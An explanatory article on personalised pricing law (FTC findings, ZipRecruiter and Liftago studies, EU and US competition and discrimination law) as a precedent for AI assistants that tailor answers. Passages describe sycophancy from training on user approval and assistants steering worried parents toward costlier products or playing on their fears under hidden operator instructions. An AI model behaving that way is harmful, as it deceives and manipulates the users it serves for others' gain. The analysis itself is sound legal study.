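# Personalised pricing law as a precedent for AI systems that tailor their answers to each user

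## What are personalised prices and personalised AI answers?

Personalised pricing means setting a price for one person using data about that person. A shop that knows a customer's address, past orders and browsing habits can estimate the most that customer would pay for something, known as their willingness to pay, and charge accordingly. Critics call the practice surveillance pricing, a term that also appears in several US laws. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can use much the same data to adapt what they tell each user. An AI answer is personalised if what the system says or recommends depends on who the user is or on what the system infers about them. Legislators and regulators have written a good deal about when a seller may personalise a price but far less about when an AI system may personalise an answer, so pricing law is an obvious place to look for precedents.

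Charging everyone the same price is a fairly recent custom. *Issue Spotlight*, a staff paper from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dates it to the 1870s, when sellers began putting price tags on goods that buyers had previously haggled over. The tag let a customer assume that the next person in the shop would be offered the same price. That assumption is weaker online because shoppers cannot see each other's screens. It is uncertain how often sellers take advantage of this.

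### What counts as a personalised price

Personalised pricing has no generally accepted definition. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, defines it broadly as charging final consumers different prices based on their characteristics and conduct, with higher prices for those willing to pay more.

Dynamic pricing differs from personalised pricing because it changes a price for everyone as supply and demand change. For example, a taxi ride costs more in a rainstorm whoever books it. The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) distinguishes such changes from personalised prices, even when they are so local that fares differ between adjoining neighbourhoods. The agency also treats insurance and credit as special cases because their prices have to reflect each customer's risk.

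The statutes use these terms inconsistently. Maryland's 2026 grocery law uses "dynamic pricing" to mean a price set from a consumer's personal data, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). New York's law defines "personalized algorithmic pricing" as one type of dynamic pricing (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*). Readers therefore have to rely on each statute's definition rather than its label.

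Group discounts are closer to personalised prices. A student discount depends on one fact about the buyer and gives every student the same price, and shops usually display it at the till. But group and personalised pricing differ only in degree. A seller who sets a price for new parents in one postcode who shop after midnight may be setting it for just three people.

Some loyalty schemes personalise prices and others don't. A supermarket that gives every cardholder 10% off is not personalising its prices, and Maryland exempts schemes that any consumer may join. But a shop can also use card data to offer individual coupons, and if it withholds them from loyal customers, those customers pay more than others. Gonzaga cites press reports from 2012 that the US chains Safeway and Kroger set higher prices for loyal customers than for people who switched between brands.

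Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges different prices for similar products for reasons other than cost, and they divide it into three degrees:

- First-degree: every buyer pays exactly his or her full willingness to pay, which would require the seller to know each buyer perfectly.
- Second-degree: the seller offers several versions at different prices and lets buyers choose, as airlines do with economy and business class.
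- Third-degree: the seller sets a separate price for each recognisable group, as with student tickets.

Personalised pricing mostly falls between group pricing and perfect first-degree price discrimination. Gonzaga adds that a seller who customises the product as well as the price may be practising a very fine-grained form of second-degree price discrimination.

### How a seller personalises a price

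The seller first collects data. Customers volunteer some of it, such as a delivery address or a date of birth. The seller also observes what device they use, what they have bought before and how quickly they click. Software then infers things customers never disclosed, such as their income or state of health.

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing and targeting services to hand over information about their tools. It published early findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey (FTC, 2025). The six companies together served at least 250 clients. Some tools record whether a shopper has highlighted a product's name with the mouse, how far down the page the shopper scrolled, and how much of a video played before the shopper closed it. Other tools merge data from several sources into one profile and attach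 it to a browser cookie or an email address.

The next step is profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits, situation or likely behaviour. It can be as crude as guessing that a shopper who sorts results by lowest price is short of money. Willingness to pay is harder to estimate because sellers can't observe it directly. They see only whether a particular visitor bought at a particular price. From many such visits, an analyst can fit a statistical model that estimates how likely a person with certain traits is to buy at each possible price.

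For each possible price, the seller can then multiply the profit on a sale by the chance of making it, and choose the price with the largest result. This price will normally be below the buyer's estimated limit, because the estimate may be wrong and a competitor may be cheaper.

The seller may also keep every price the same and change what each shopper sees. Gonzaga calls this price steering and distinguishes it from personalised pricing. People willing to pay more see more expensive products, but each product has the same price for everyone. FTC staff use the term "surveillance pricing" to cover the selection of products as well as their prices. The choice of term matters legally because a rule that covers only prices may not apply to a reordered list of products.

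### The new parent and the thermometer

The best-known example in the FTC findings is a case of steering. A retailer's software classifies a shopper as a new parent. When that shopper searches for baby thermometers in the retailer's app, the first page shows higher-priced models, chosen partly using the shopper's home zip code and the time of purchase. The FTC staff add that a retailer might infer from an order of infant formula with fast delivery that the parent is in a hurry and therefore less sensitive to price.

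The staff made this example up. The agency may publish what companies tell it under such orders only in aggregated or anonymised form, so it used hypothetical cases to announce the findings. Some of the companies disputed that their tools set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the agency was publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". That description is fair, and the thermometer example is evidence of what the tools could do, not of what any shop has done. Still, the example is not far-fetched. Gonzaga mentions a 2012 report that the US retailer Target gave customers "pregnancy scores" and sent coupons for baby products to those who scored highly.

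### How an AI assistant comes to tailor

The simplest source of information about a user is the conversation. A language model produces each reply from all the text that precedes it, so any detail the user has mentioned can affect the answer. For example, someone who types at three in the morning that a newborn feels hot has told the assistant most of what the retailer in the FTC's example had to infer.

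Stored memory carries such details from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources: past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks through these for whatever seems relevant to the question. Much of this is useful. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a kindergarten teacher with 25 pupils who prefers 50-minute lessons gets lesson plans of that length without having to ask again. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account.

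Users can see and control some of this personalisation. They can switch memory off, correct it, or open a temporary chat without it, although OpenAI still makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk safety situations. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

Many people use a model through another business, such as a shop or a bank, that has built a service on it. The AI industry calls that business the operator. The operator writes standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user usually cannot read. These instructions may only set the tone, but they may also tell the model to bring up the shop's own brand whenever a customer mentions a baby. The answer then has a hidden aim, which is a goal that the user neither set nor would expect.

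Training on user approval works more slowly. Developers collect judgements of a model's answers, from paid raters or from users who press a thumbs-up button, and adjust the model to make the kinds of answer people liked more likely. If anxious parents reward reassurance, the model may gradually start reassuring anyone who writes like an anxious parent. This can happen without anyone intending it, writing a rule about parents or storing the label "new parent" in a database. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to tell users what they want to hear even though doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

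### What an assistant can change

Suppose a user asks how to tell whether a baby has a fever, and the assistant has a stored record that this user has a newborn. The answer could differ in several ways from the one a stranger would get. The examples are invented.

| What changes | What the new parent gets |
| --- | --- |
| Style | Short sentences, no jargon, a calm tone |
| Facts included | A warning that 38°C or more in a baby under three months needs prompt medical attention |
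| Advice | A suggestion to use a plain digital thermometer and leave ear thermometers until the baby is older |
| Persuasion | An appeal to the fear of missing a fever in the night |
| Product recommendation | One named model at the top of the answer, with a link to buy it |

Few people would object to the warning, and a parent might well be angry not to get it. The appeal to fear is more troubling, and whether it amounts to manipulation depends on a definition that philosophers and lawyers dispute. The rows also overlap. An assistant that recommends an expensive thermometer without mentioning that a cheap one works as well has changed only which facts it includes, but the omission steers the user toward the expensive one.

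ChatGPT's shopping research feature already tailors product recommendations, drawing on past conversations and memory to produce what OpenAI calls a personalised buyer's guide. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, product results are not advertisements, and the company's partnerships do not influence them. ChatGPT also shows advertisements to some users, which OpenAI matches to the topic of the conversation and past chats, among other things. OpenAI states that these advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers. These assurances concern money from advertisers and partners, and don't address how far the user's own profile may shape a recommendation.

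### One profile, three uses

The FTC's thermometer example can also be extended to prices and AI answers. The extension below is hypothetical, and its figures are invented.

Personalised pricing can raise the price that some customers pay. A shop buys a thermometer for $12 and can sell it for either $20 or $28. Among ordinary visitors, 50% would buy at $20 and 15% at $28, so the shop's average profit per visitor is $4.00 at the lower price and $2.40 at the higher one. Among new parents, 60% would buy at $20 and 45% at $28, so the average profit is $4.80 at the lower price and $7.20 at the higher one. If the shop can recognise new parents, it will charge them $28 and everyone else $20. If it had to charge everyone the same one of these prices, it would choose $20 unless new parents made up more than 40% of its visitors. That $20 is the baseline, the price a new parent would have paid without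 tailoring.

Now suppose the shop stocks two models, one at $20 and one at $28, and charges everyone the same price for each. It uses the profile only to reorder the list, so new parents see the $28 model at the top and the $20 model on the second page. This example comes from the FTC, with numbers added.

Finally, the parent asks an AI assistant which thermometer to buy. The assistant has the same profile and recommends the $28 model, saying that accuracy matters more with a newborn. That may be true, but the operator may also earn a commission, or training may have favoured answers that make worried parents feel they have bought the best. As in the other two cases, the parent pays $8 more than the cheaper model costs, but this time no price has changed and no list has been reordered.

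The question is which of the legal limits on the higher price carry over to the assistant's advice. The limits come from several bodies of law:

- Anti-discrimination law forbids sellers to treat people worse on grounds such as race or sex.
- Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive and unfair commercial practices.
- Competition law restrains firms with substantial market power from abusing it, in some countries by exploiting their own customers.
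- Data-protection law governs whether a firm may collect personal data and build profiles from it in the first place.
- New pricing statutes deal with the practice by name: New York requires sellers to disclose it, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, as the Associated Press' *FTC proposes requiring transparency about personalized pricing* (2026) reports, have prohibited it in grocery stores.

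## Does personalised pricing harm buyers, and when does competition law step in?

A new parent who pays $28 for a thermometer that would otherwise have cost $20 is worse off. It is harder to say whether buyers as a group are worse off, because a seller that can charge some people more may also profit by charging others less, including some who would not have bought at the old price.

### Three buyers and one seller

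Suppose three people would pay up to $10, $7 and $4 for the same product, and each unit costs the seller $2. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it will charge $7, which sells two units for a total profit of $10. A price of $10 would sell one unit for a profit of $8, and a price of $4 would sell three for a total profit of $6.

A buyer's gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is the most the buyer would pay minus the price. The table compares the single price with two kinds of personalised pricing.

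| Pricing | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single price | $7 for everyone | $10 | $3 | $13 |
| Perfect personalisation | $10, $7, $4 | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Imperfect personalisation | $9, $6, $3 | $12 | $3 | $15 |

Both kinds of personalised pricing raise the total gain to buyers and seller by $2, because the third buyer now gets something worth $4 that costs $2 to supply. With perfect personalisation, the seller keeps that whole $2. The first buyer pays $3 more, the second pays $7 as before, and the third pays the full $4 and so gains nothing by buying.

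Real sellers have to guess how much each buyer would pay, and a cautious seller will guess low. At prices of $9, $6 and $3, the buyers' combined gain is $3, the same as under the single price, but the first buyer is $2 worse off and the other two are each $1 better off. The combined figure doesn't show these changes.

How much buyers will pay depends on urgency and a lack of alternatives as well as income. Defenders of personalised pricing often assume that the people who pay more are richer, which may be true on average, but a parent with a feverish baby at three in the morning will pay a lot for a thermometer on almost any income.

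Whether personalised pricing harms buyers also depends on the single price it is compared with. If competition had held that price down to $4, the buyers' combined gain would have been $9, and even the imperfect personalised prices would leave them much worse off. Studies of real markets have the same problem.

### Job adverts and taxi rides

The most direct evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an American website where employers advertise jobs. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports two experiments the researchers ran there in 2015, concentrating on small employers. In the first, the site quoted each of 7,867 prospective customers a monthly price chosen at random from ten options between $19 and $399. Doubling the usual price of $99 to $199 reduced sales by only a quarter, so the site had been charging far less than it could.

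Employers had already filled in a registration form about the job, its location and its benefits. Dubé and Misra used the answers to estimate how different employers respond to price. They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personalised prices ran from $126 to $6,292, and 63% of employers would have paid less than $327. Total consumer surplus would still have fallen by 25%, because the employers facing the highest prices would have lost more than the majority gained. If prices had been capped at $499, the most that ZipRecruiter's managers were likely to consider, surplus would have fallen by only 2%.

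The second experiment tested the prices on new customers. The site charged some of them $99, others $249 and the rest a personalised price of up to $499. Personalised prices brought in $41.59 per prospective small employer, compared with $37.79 at $249 and $22.57 at $99. The advantage over $249 narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but the results were close to what the model had predicted.

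The finding that most employers gain depends heavily on the $327 baseline, a price ZipRecruiter never adopted. Every personalised price in the model was above the $99 that the site had been charging, so every employer loses compared with that price. Most would also have paid more than the $249 the site charged after the first experiment, since the median personalised price was $277. Dubé and Misra defend the baseline by arguing, reasonably, that a maturing company would have learned to charge the profit-maximising price anyway.

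Two other findings complicate the case for simple rules. Employers who got lower prices tended to be smaller, with about 10 employees against 20 for the others, so a policymaker who cares most about the customers with least to gain might prefer personalised prices. Limiting the data that the seller could use sometimes reduced consumer surplus further, so a partial limit on data does not necessarily give buyers part of the protection of a ban.

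ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, but *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) covers households, using 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Nearby drivers bid for each ride, and the passenger picks a bid, often choosing between a cheaper taxi and a quicker one. The economists followed the same passengers over many rides to estimate how much each person valued their time. The average was $13.21 an hour, and the most impatient quarter of passengers valued their time about three and a half times as highly as the most patient quarter.

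Buchholz and colleagues simulated what would happen if Liftago began personalising its fares, allowing for how drivers would react. Personalised fares would benefit 62.5% of passengers but reduce consumer surplus by 2.5%, compared with fares the platform set without using passengers' histories. Drivers and the platform would gain more than passengers would lose.

If Liftago replaced the drivers' competing bids with its own fares, without looking at anyone's history, consumer surplus would fall by 36% and drivers' profits by 74%. On these estimates, passengers would lose much more from a platform setting fares than from it personalising them. Charging everyone more for a shorter wait would also give the platform about two-thirds of the extra profit it could make by pricing on each passenger's impatience.

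### What rivals change

Both studies look at a seller with little competition. Competition can reverse the result, as *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) explains with a standard model of two shops at opposite ends of a street. Each shopper prefers the nearer shop, and everyone buys from one or the other. If the shops know where every shopper lives, the farther shop will cut its price to cost to win a customer. The nearer shop can then charge no more than cost plus what its convenience is worth to that customer. If costs are zero and both shops would otherwise charge everyone 1, a shopper who lives a quarter of the way along the street pays 0.5. In this version of the model, nobody pays more than they would if each shop charged everyone the same price.

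But the model assumes that shoppers are spread evenly along the street and that all of them buy. If shoppers cluster in the middle, competition for them keeps the single price low, and people who strongly prefer one shop pay more under personalised pricing. If some people don't buy, the effect on buyers as a group depends mainly on how many a single price would shut out of the market. Personalised pricing tends to help buyers when that number is small and hurt them when it is large, partly because some people value only one seller's product above its cost, and that seller can charge them as a monopolist would. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with two sellers, personalised pricing starts to hurt buyers as a group once a single price would exclude somewhere between 18% and 29% of them, depending on how tastes vary.

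Buyers can be worst off when only some sellers have the data to personalise prices. Amazon, for example, knows far more about shoppers than the small retailers who sell similar goods on its site. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, sellers without data each post a single price, and then sellers with data make personal offers. When production is cheap and most people buy, consumers are worse off than if every seller personalised or none did. The better-informed seller can use a targeted discount to win buyers who would have been happier with a rival's product, and the difference in information makes it easier for sellers to divide up the market. When production is expensive, consumer welfare in the mixed market falls between the other two cases.

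Rhodes and Zhou conclude that consumers may sometimes benefit if the law makes a data-rich seller share its data with rivals or stop personalising prices. Their model assumes that sellers with data know each buyer's preferences perfectly. No real seller does, so the model is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

### Who charges personal prices?

There is little direct evidence of how many sellers set personal prices. In August 2026 a proposed FTC policy statement still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood". The agency's 2025 staff findings on companies that supply pricing tools give some idea of the potential market. Those companies' clients included grocery stores, clothes shops, car rental firms and online casinos, and several suppliers claimed that their tools raised revenue by 2–5%. But according to the staff, some of the tools only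 set prices for whole stores, so the number of clients does not show how many sellers charge individuals different prices. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

Outsiders have trouble detecting personalised prices because a seller can post the same price for everyone and send individual discounts by email or through an app. The best way to check is to have many people shop for the same thing at once. In September 2025, researchers from the nonprofit product tester Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union did this on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how 437 volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers could use 193 of the submissions.

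About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway store in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

The researchers then tested whether age, race, sex, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found that none did. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data, but acknowledged that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. The test results fit that account, but the sample was only 193 volunteers who do not represent the population, so the study cannot rule out small effects or effects of traits it did not measure.

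The investigation therefore found random price tests rather than personalised prices. In a random test, buyers pay different amounts because a computer assigns prices by chance, regardless of what the seller knows about them. A law against using personal data to set prices would not cover these tests.

Random tests still matter because they can give a seller the information it needs to personalise prices later. Dubé and Misra learned from their first experiment, a random price test, which employers would accept a higher price. Groundwork Collaborative says Instacart's pricing software could already use details such as age and household income in its experiments, although Instacart denies having done so.

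Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year should also be read with caution. It applies the average 7% gap between basket totals to a year's groceries. A family would pay that much more than another only if it was in an expensive group on every shopping trip and the other family never was. If Instacart reassigned the groups for each trip, much of the difference would cancel out over the year.

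Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it would end its pricing experiments, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

Better evidence may come from an inquiry the FTC opened on 28 October 2026. It ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they set prices. Unlike the orders behind the earlier study, these go to the businesses that charge the public. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether prices vary with loyalty membership or personal data, and that it is asking some of the companies the same question about workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond,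 and that the inquiry is a market study rather than an accusation.

### Why the Robinson-Patman Act rarely helps shoppers

Since 1936, the Robinson-Patman Act has made it unlawful in the United States, in some circumstances, to charge different buyers different prices for goods "of like grade and quality". Congress passed it to protect small shops from chain stores that could demand better terms from suppliers, and it still works best for that purpose. In December 2024, for example, the FTC used it to sue the drinks distributor Southern Glazer's, alleging that the company charged small retailers more than large chains.

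The Act does much less for someone buying groceries. It covers goods but not services, so it does not apply to flights, taxi rides or job adverts. Even for goods, the buyer has to show a threat to competition. A corner shop can do that if its supplier charges the supermarket next door less, because the two shops compete for the same customers. Two parents who pay different prices for a thermometer are not competing sellers, so they cannot show a threat to competition in this way.

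The Act also protects a seller's own rivals, but in *Brooke Group* (1993) the Supreme Court made their claims hard to win. A rival must show that the seller priced below cost and had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses later. A shop that charges new parents an extra $8 is raising its price, which is nearly the opposite of pricing below cost.

General US antitrust law does not fill the gap. In *Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court said that a monopolist may lawfully charge a monopoly price if it did not gain or keep its monopoly by anticompetitive conduct. Groundwork Collaborative suggests using the FTC's power to stop "unfair methods of competition". In 2022 the agency cited legislative history suggesting that such methods might include price discrimination unrelated to differences in cost. A case on behalf of shoppers would be novel, and legislative history is weak support for it.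 The FTC's August 2026 proposal relies instead on its separate powers over deceptive and unfair practices.

### What EU law asks of a dominant firm

European law goes further because it can condemn a dominant firm for exploiting its own customers. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abusing a dominant position, but not holding one. A firm is dominant, roughly, when it has enough economic strength to act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Two of the examples of abuse listed in Article 102 are relevant to personalised prices.

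One way a dominant seller can break competition law is by imposing unfair prices. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice asked whether a price was excessive compared with the seller's costs and, if so, whether it was unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. Personalised pricing could provide some of the evidence. In the three-buyer example, the seller charges one person $9 for something that costs it $2, and sells the same thing to someone else for $3 at a profit. If that seller is dominant, it cannot easily argue that it needs the $9 to cover the unit's cost.

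Such cases are rare, however. Authorities are wary of acting as price regulators and have tended to pursue large, obvious increases. The European Commission's case against the drug company Aspen ended in 2021 when Aspen promised to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by 73% on average. A moderate surcharge that falls on different people each week would be much harder to pursue.

The other example is discrimination, which Article 102 describes as applying different conditions to equivalent transactions with "other trading parties" and so placing them at a competitive disadvantage. The Court of Justice explained this wording in *MEO* (2018). A Portuguese organisation that collected royalties for performers had charged the television company MEO more than its competitor NOS. The Court held that this was an abuse only if the price difference could distort competition between the two companies,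 given factors such as the size and duration of the difference and the customers' bargaining power. MEO did not have to put a figure on the harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether a consumer can be a trading party in this sense. Some argue that, in ordinary language, someone who buys a thermometer is trading with the shop. They add that it would be odd if a law meant to benefit consumers protected a television company from discrimination but not its viewers. Others object that consumers do not compete with one another and so cannot suffer a competitive disadvantage. *MEO* strengthens this objection because it makes distortion of competition between the customers an essential part of the test.

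The dispute may be avoidable, since the list of abuses in Article 102 is not exhaustive. In 1999 the Commission found that the organisers of the 1998 football World Cup had abused their dominance by selling some tickets only to people with an address in France. It held that the law could protect consumers directly, even without an effect on competition between firms. The case concerned access to tickets rather than their price, and the fine was a symbolic €1,000. Still, a consumer facing discriminatory prices from a dominant firm would probably do better to argue that the price or terms are unfair than to claim a competitive disadvantage.

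### When sellers share an algorithm

Personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion raise different legal questions, though people often discuss them together. In collusion, competing sellers coordinate their prices, which may be the same for every customer. Article 101 of the same EU treaty and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit anticompetitive agreements even if none of the firms is dominant. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that rival landlords gave it confidential data and used its advice to align their rents.

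Personalised pricing can both harm buyers and raise competition concerns when competitors buy their personalisation software from the same supplier. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that, in a model with two firms, consumers do worse as the firms' algorithms become more alike. If only one algorithm marks a shopper as willing to pay a lot, the shopper can take the other firm's cheaper offer, but if both do, there may be no cheaper offer to take. This can happen without the firms agreeing on anything, and the rules on collusion do not apply without some form of agreement or coordination.

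### Assistants that favour their owners

The concept of dominance is easiest to apply to AI answers when an assistant's owner also sells what it recommends. The closest precedent is *Google Shopping*, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, but said that a dominant firm does not break the law every time it favours its own product. The Court relied on the circumstances of the case, including how much traffic rivals got from Google's search pages.

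An AI assistant could disadvantage a rival more than a search page can, because it may recommend one thermometer and never mention another, whereas a demoted rival still appears somewhere in the search results. If the assistant were dominant and thermometer makers depended on it to reach customers, the reasoning in *Google Shopping* would fit well. But an authority would first have to define the market by deciding whether a chatbot competes with search engines, shopping sites or only other chatbots.

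The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, without requiring proof of dominance in each case. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. In March 2025 the Commission told Google's parent company, Alphabet, that in its preliminary view Google Search was breaking this rule.

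Although the Act dates from 2022, its wording suits AI assistants fairly well. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, and its definition of ranking applies even when the user receives only one result. But its duties apply only to services that the Commission has designated. These have included Google Search and Amazon's marketplace since September 2023, and by the end of 2025 they included no virtual assistant. The rule is therefore easier to apply to AI answers inside Google Search than to those of a separate chatbot such as ChatGPT.

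Article 102 applies without a prior designation, and the Commission has already begun to use it in this area. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing its position by restricting rival AI companies' access to WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own assistant. The case concerns which assistants people can reach, not what an assistant tells them.

Self-preferencing rules also deal with unequal treatment of products, whereas tailoring means treating users differently. A designated assistant that promoted its owner's thermometer only to new parents would probably break the rules, because it would be favouring that product over its rivals. If it instead used the parents' profile to show them the most expensive thermometer from an unrelated manufacturer, they would lose just as much money, but the assistant would not have favoured its owner's products. If the manufacturer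 paid for the recommendation, the problem is more likely to be deception.

### Harm without market power

Competition law also does little about an assistant whose owner has no market power. A small online shop can instruct its chatbot to play on a parent's fear of missing a fever, and Article 102 will not apply because the parent could have gone elsewhere, even though the parent may not have known there was any reason to. Rhodes and Zhou's results suggest that pricing has the same gap, since buyers in their model can lose when a few sellers have better data, even if none of those sellers would count as dominant.

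Market share also doesn't measure how much one person relies on an assistant. Someone who has spent two years telling it about their health, money and family may find it hard to switch, and may trust its advice more than someone new to it would. A company with 3% of the market can have many users like that. Competition authorities sometimes consider how hard it is for customers to switch, but they do so to decide whether a firm has power over a market.

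Even when a firm is dominant, a free answer is hard to assess as an unfair price. But the law can also treat terms other than price as exploitative. In 2019, Germany's competition authority applied national law to Facebook's practice of combining users' data from different sources without proper consent. A similar case against a dominant AI assistant is conceivable, but the authority would need to identify terms or conduct across many users, and a biased answer to one anxious parent would provide little evidence of either. If a thousand small shops independently ran chatbots that gave such answers, a competition authority would find neither a dominant firm nor a cartel.

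## When is treating people differently unlawful discrimination?

Discrimination law applies to firms of any size, not just dominant ones, so a corner shop can break it by charging women more than men. But the worse treatment must be linked to a protected trait such as race, sex or disability, and most of the facts that interest a seller are not protected. Charging people more because they are in a hurry is price discrimination to an economist, but it usually doesn't break discrimination law. The new parent who pays $28 for a thermometer is a borderline case. Few laws protect shoppers from being treated worse because they are parents, but under EU law a seller who treats a woman worse because of maternity commits sex discrimination.

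### Postcodes and phones

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a car wash gives a discount only to women. US lawyers call this disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The closest American idea is disparate impact.

A seller can discriminate indirectly without knowing anyone's race or sex. Suppose a shop charges $28 for a thermometer in one postcode and $20 in another, because its sales data show that people in the first will pay more. Each postcode has 1,000 buyers, and 700 in the first and 200 in the second belong to an ethnic minority. Minority buyers then pay $26.22 on average, and everyone else pays $22.18. The postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, meaning data that stands in for it.

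Deleting the postcode may not help. If minority shoppers in this town tend to own certain phone models, software that sets prices by phone model will reproduce part of the same pattern. Several weak proxies together can also indicate who belongs to the minority as well as one strong proxy can. In a real case, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2015 that The Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, varied the price of a course by postcode, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price.

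The legal result depends on why the shop uses the proxy. If it chose the postcode to charge the minority more, the discrimination is direct. If it had another reason, a court has to decide whether that reason justifies the disadvantage. Higher delivery costs might justify it. It is less clear that the shop can rely on people in the first postcode being willing to pay more, since it could defend any profitable price difference that way.

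Proxies also help regulators find discrimination. When a lender holds no data on race, investigators may estimate it from each customer's surname and address. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, calls this method unreliable and cites criticism of its high error rates for minorities. The objection has some merit, but without such an estimate nobody outside the company can tell whether one group pays more.

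### What EU law requires of sellers

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and its 2004 directive on sex equality forbid direct and indirect discrimination in goods and services offered to the public. Neither directive requires proof that the seller meant to discriminate.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a case where a customer's district could act as a proxy for ethnic origin. A Bulgarian electricity company had fixed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said it did this to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained that she couldn't read her meter. The Court held that the Race Equality Directive protected her too, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could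 still be indirect discrimination. The case is a useful precedent for AI answers because the dispute was about how the company provided its service, not about the price or a refusal to supply it.

Accurate statistics do not necessarily make a difference in treatment lawful. The 2004 directive barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, but let member states allow it where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged that exemption, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, even though insurers could prove that women had fewer serious car accidents. The Court's reasoning was fairly narrow. It held that a directive whose purpose was equal treatment could not contain an exemption with no time limit, which leaves open whether other uses of group statistics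 are discriminatory.

Guidelines that the European Commission published after the judgment allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are real risk factors in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even if men buy most of those cars, because the engine affects the cost of insuring the driver. A seller who based the price of a thermometer on the buyer's phone would find it harder to make this argument, because the phone doesn't affect the thermometer's cost.

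EU law also restricts sellers from offering different terms based on customers' nationality or residence. The Services Directive of 2006 forbids such differences in the general conditions for using a service unless objective criteria, such as the extra cost of serving distant customers, directly justify them. The Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 adds stricter rules for some cross-border sales. Under that regulation, a German who buys web hosting from a French site is entitled to the terms the site would give a French customer. But the seller may run national websites with different prices, provided it lets foreigners buy from them. These rules apply to conditions that a trader sets for the public at large, so a seller might argue that they don't cover a price calculated for one person. It would be odd if customers had less protection the more finely a seller discriminated between them.

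EU discrimination rules on goods and services do not cover age. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to add age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but the member states had not agreed to it by the end of 2025. Some national laws cover age, including Britain's Equality Act 2010.

### The American patchwork

The United States has no general federal law against discriminatory prices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most shops, and it does not mention sex. No federal statute plainly forbids a shop from charging women more than men for the same product.

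Some states go much further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles everyone to "full and equal" services in all business establishments. The leading case on pricing by personal traits under the Act is *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 2018. In 2015, the dating app Tinder launched a premium service that allegedly cost $19.99 a month for people aged 30 or over and $9.99 or $14.99 for younger users. Tinder replied that its market tests had shown younger people to be "more budget constrained", and a trial judge dismissed the claim.

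The appeal court reinstated the case. It reasoned that the Act protects individuals, and that some people over 30 earn less than some people under 30, even if the older group earns more on average. It gave the example of a grocer who charges an unemployed 31-year-old twice as much as a 28-year-old with a job. The court also held that the pursuit of profit could not excuse the difference. It treated discounts for children and pensioners differently because legislation showed a public policy in favour of helping them.

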